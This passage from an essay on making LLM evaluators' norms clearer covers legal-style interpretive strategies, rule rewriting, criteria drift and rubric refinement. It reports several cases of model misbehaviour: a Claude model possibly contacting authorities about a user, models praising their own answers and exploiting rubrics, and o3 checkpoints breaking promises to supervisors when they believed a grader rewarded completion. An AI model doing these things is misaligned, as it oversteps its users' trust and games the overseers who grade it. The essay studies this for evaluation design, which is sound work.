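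Vague rules can also affect conduct. In *Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI*, a blog post about the study, Nadeem, He and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a Claude Opus model might try to contact the authorities about a user's grave wrongdoing. They suggest that a rule to prefer responses "less risky for humanity in the long run" could explain this behavior. That is conjecture, but the rule can be read that way, and nobody had ruled out the explanation.

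### Prescribed readings

Courts limit disagreement by agreeing on how to read a text. He et al. wrote 12 interpretive strategies, ten of them adapted from legal canons. "Narrow" keeps to the ordinary meaning of the words, and "Broad" follows the rule's purpose. "Negative Implication" treats anything missing from a list as deliberately left out, and "Surplus Meaning" treats every word as adding something. They gave all five models the same strategy and remeasured the entropy for the five most disputed rules.

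| The response must | No strategy | Best strategy | Worst strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Show a desire only for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Make few assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Show caution and conservative judgement | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

The best strategy differed from rule to rule, and picking it after seeing the results makes the method look better than it is. Surplus Meaning, the best single strategy overall, lowered average disagreement across the five rules from 0.67 to 0.52, or by 23 percent, so most of the disagreement remained. A strategy can also create disagreement on cases where the models had agreed. For the rule about humanity's benefit, every strategy except Surplus Meaning added more entropy to the agreed cases, on average,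 than it removed from the disputed ones.

Leaving out a strategy also affects how the evaluator judges. When He and colleagues gave no instruction, all five models tended to side with Broad in cases where Narrow and Broad led to opposite judgements, though a few rules showed the reverse pattern. A developer who wants the evaluator to read a norm by its wording therefore has to say so.

### Rewritten rules

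He and colleagues also tried changing the rules themselves, much as an agency clarifies a vague statute. A small model proposed new wordings, and a larger one, Qwen2.5-32B, judged conversations under each wording 12 times, once with each strategy. Training rewarded the small model when the 12 judgements agreed and when the new wording stayed close to the old. The table gives the results on 5,000 conversations not used in training.

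| Original rule | Rewritten rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
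| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Average disagreement fell from 0.34 to 0.04. This drop is much larger than the one from prescribed readings, but the two aren't comparable because the rewriting test covered different rules and used one model reading in 12 ways instead of five models. The rewriting test also started with less disagreement. Its initial average of 0.34 is below the 0.41 that would result if exactly one of the 12 readings dissented in every case.

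Some of the improvement probably came from changing what the rules require. The first rule originally required replies to oppose torture, so a cake recipe arguably broke it. The revised rule only requires replies not to promote torture. Nearly every ordinary reply complies with a rule like this, which leaves little to dispute. Most of the seven people who compared the two versions still found no substantial change in meaning.

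A simpler method, which relied on prompting and had no reward for staying close to the original, went badly wrong on the last rule. It produced a requirement that every response include an original song or rhyme promoting safety, which evaluators could apply very consistently.

### A clearer norm or a shared error

Agreement among evaluators is good evidence of a correct reading only if their mistakes are independent. If five models are each right 81 percent of the time and err independently, they are wrong in fewer than one in a thousand of the cases where all five agree. Now suppose they all make the same mistake in 10 percent of cases, perhaps those about children's doses, and in the rest they err independently and are each right 90 percent of the time. Each model is still right 81 percent of the time overall, but about 16 percent of their unanimous verdicts are wrong.

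Models that learned from similar text are likely to share some mistakes, and this panel's common leaning towards broad readings suggests that its models shared some habits. Agreement within one model is even weaker evidence. When Qwen2.5-32B read the equality rule under different strategies, the entropy never rose above 0.03, which made it the most settled of all 56 rules. Yet the five models disagreed about this rule more than any other. A developer who tested a new norm on a single model could easily have mistaken it for the clearest in the set.

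He and colleagues acknowledge that their rewriting method doesn't guarantee that a rule keeps its author's intent. To check this, the norm's author should mark about 50 cases before seeing the new wording. If the evaluators agree with each other more often after the rewrite and their verdicts also match the author's marks more often, the norm is clearer. If only agreement rises, the evaluators may have settled on the same mistake. The developer should also compare the share of cases that comply before and after the rewrite. A jump from 60 to 99 percent means the new wording has changed the norm.

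### Criteria that people revise as they grade

The author's own marks can change too. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shreya Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners use a tool that helped them write checks for a model's output. The finding about people still applies, though the models in the study are long out of date. Several participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two at first rejected any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. The paper calls this "criteria drift".

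One participant twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier marks, so an early mistake became a standard in a single afternoon. Shankar and colleagues compare better practice to how teachers adjust a marking scheme as they read and then regrade the earlier papers. They also doubt that criteria ever settle completely, because people had adapted them to a particular model's outputs. If the model changes, the reasons for the criteria may change too.

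### Norms for a model that is still training

During training, the model constantly changes in response to the norms. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) cites models that learned to praise their own answers, for instance by announcing that the advice that followed was the most relevant, and evaluators often believed them. A rubric written before training is unlikely to forbid this self-praise, because no answer contained it yet.

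Rezaei and colleagues therefore add criteria as training proceeds. At each step they take eight answers from the current model and pair them with answers from an earlier version. Another model lists the differences that the rubric doesn't cover, turns them into weighted criteria and removes duplicates. The human-written criteria stay in place. Rezaei and colleagues also prove that the error in the training signal is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. The proof assumes that the criteria already in the rubric are right, so it doesn't apply if a bad one has been added.

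Qwen-2.5-7B had a win rate of 46.4 percent on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general requests, when trained with the human-written rubrics alone. Training with the added criteria raised this to 55.0 percent. With a correction for answer length, the win rate rose only from 28.0 to 30.4 percent, so much of the gain may have come from longer answers. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, accuracy rose from 36.2 to 38.1 percent. Adding the same general requirements to every rubric, a simpler alternative, lowered the AlpacaEval win rate to 44.4 percent.

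Fixed rubrics also lose their value as answers improve, because good answers satisfy every criterion and tie. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, show why this matters so much. In the standard theory, training multiplies the probability of each answer by

$$e^{r/\beta}$$

where $r$ is its reward and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from its starting point. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the best-scoring tenth of the original answers supplies 63 percent of what the trained model writes, and the lower half supplies less than 1 percent. An evaluator that misjudges poor answers therefore does little harm, while one that misjudges the best answers spoils most of the result.

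Zhang and colleagues refined their rubrics by repeatedly taking the two highest-scoring answers to a question and asking a model what distinguished them. In one medical case, two strong answers tied until the model added a criterion about urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. Four rounds raised agreement with a reference judge on pairs of strong answers from 40.3 to 49.2 percent, with ties counted as wrong. On weaker answers, agreement rose only from 66.2 to 68.9 percent. The reference judge, GPT-4.1, had also written the rubrics, so some of the improvement may reflect its own preferences. But a model trained on rubrics refined with more varied strong answers also improved on HealthBench, a test doctors helped write, from 0.300 to 0.351.

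In longer training runs, models trained on the original rubrics improved, then quickly got worse as they learned to exploit the rubrics. Refining the rubrics made this decline come much later but did not prevent it. A developer should expect to revise norms throughout a long run, and should keep one fixed set of cases and criteria out of training to help tell whether a rising score reflects a better model or a more lenient rubric.

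### Models that side with their grader

A model may also satisfy each new norm only because it has learned what its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete the task.

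The late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 points. These were intermediate versions, so the result doesn't describe the released model, but it shows that more training can make a model's behavior depend more on its beliefs about the grader.

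High scores under a new norm therefore don't show that a model will keep to it when it thinks nobody is grading. Højmark and colleagues warn that correcting such a model may only update its beliefs about what earns a reward in that setting. The developer should hold back some cases that test the norm but never affect the reward, including some that give no sign of a grader. An evaluator needs the same test if its developer trains it on auditors' approval, because it may learn which norms the auditors like to see in a record.

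### From a repeated choice to a norm

A choice should be considered as a standing norm when it keeps recurring, or when a single mistake could injure someone. The count alone doesn't justify a norm. If the evaluator put caution first in 37 of 40 cases, it probably does so 80 to 97 percent of the time, but that habit could still be wrong. A pharmacist should decide the same cases without seeing the evaluator's verdicts. If the pharmacist usually agrees, the developer can draft the norm, state when it applies, and attach a few decided cases from just inside its scope and a few from just outside.

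The evaluator can suggest wording, but neither it nor the team whose model it is training should approve the norm. Someone who knows the subject should approve the content, and whoever is responsible for the guideline should approve the text. They need to agree on the norm and the attached cases, but not on every reason for them. Before they approve the draft, several models from different developers should apply it to cases the pharmacist has marked.

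Once the norm is in force, the evaluator should rejudge the stored cases to which it applies. At the earlier figures of 2,000 dose cases a month and $0.05 each, a year's worth costs $1,200. What happens to a changed verdict depends on how the developer used the original:

- If the old verdict went against a person, the developer should reverse it where the new norm favours them. A person who complied with the old norm shouldn't be penalised under the new one, although a dangerous post may still have to come down.
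- If the verdict serves as a precedent, the developer should correct or delete it before the evaluator retrieves it again.
- If the verdict is in training data, the developer should replace it before the next run. A model that has already trained on it will keep what it learned, so a serious error may call for retraining.

Each norm also needs conditions for reopening it. New medical guidance should reopen a dose norm at once, and so should a new version of the evaluator or a new kind of answer from the model in training. To catch slower changes, an auditor can read 50 records a month in which the evaluator applied the norm, and reopen it if three or more of them contain faults. If the norm fails in 1 percent of cases, the auditor will reopen it by chance in about one month in 70. If it fails in 10 percent, the auditor has about an 89 percent chance of reopening it in the first month. The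 person who reviews a reopened norm should see the facts of the old cases before the old verdicts, because the verdicts may sway a person as well as a model.
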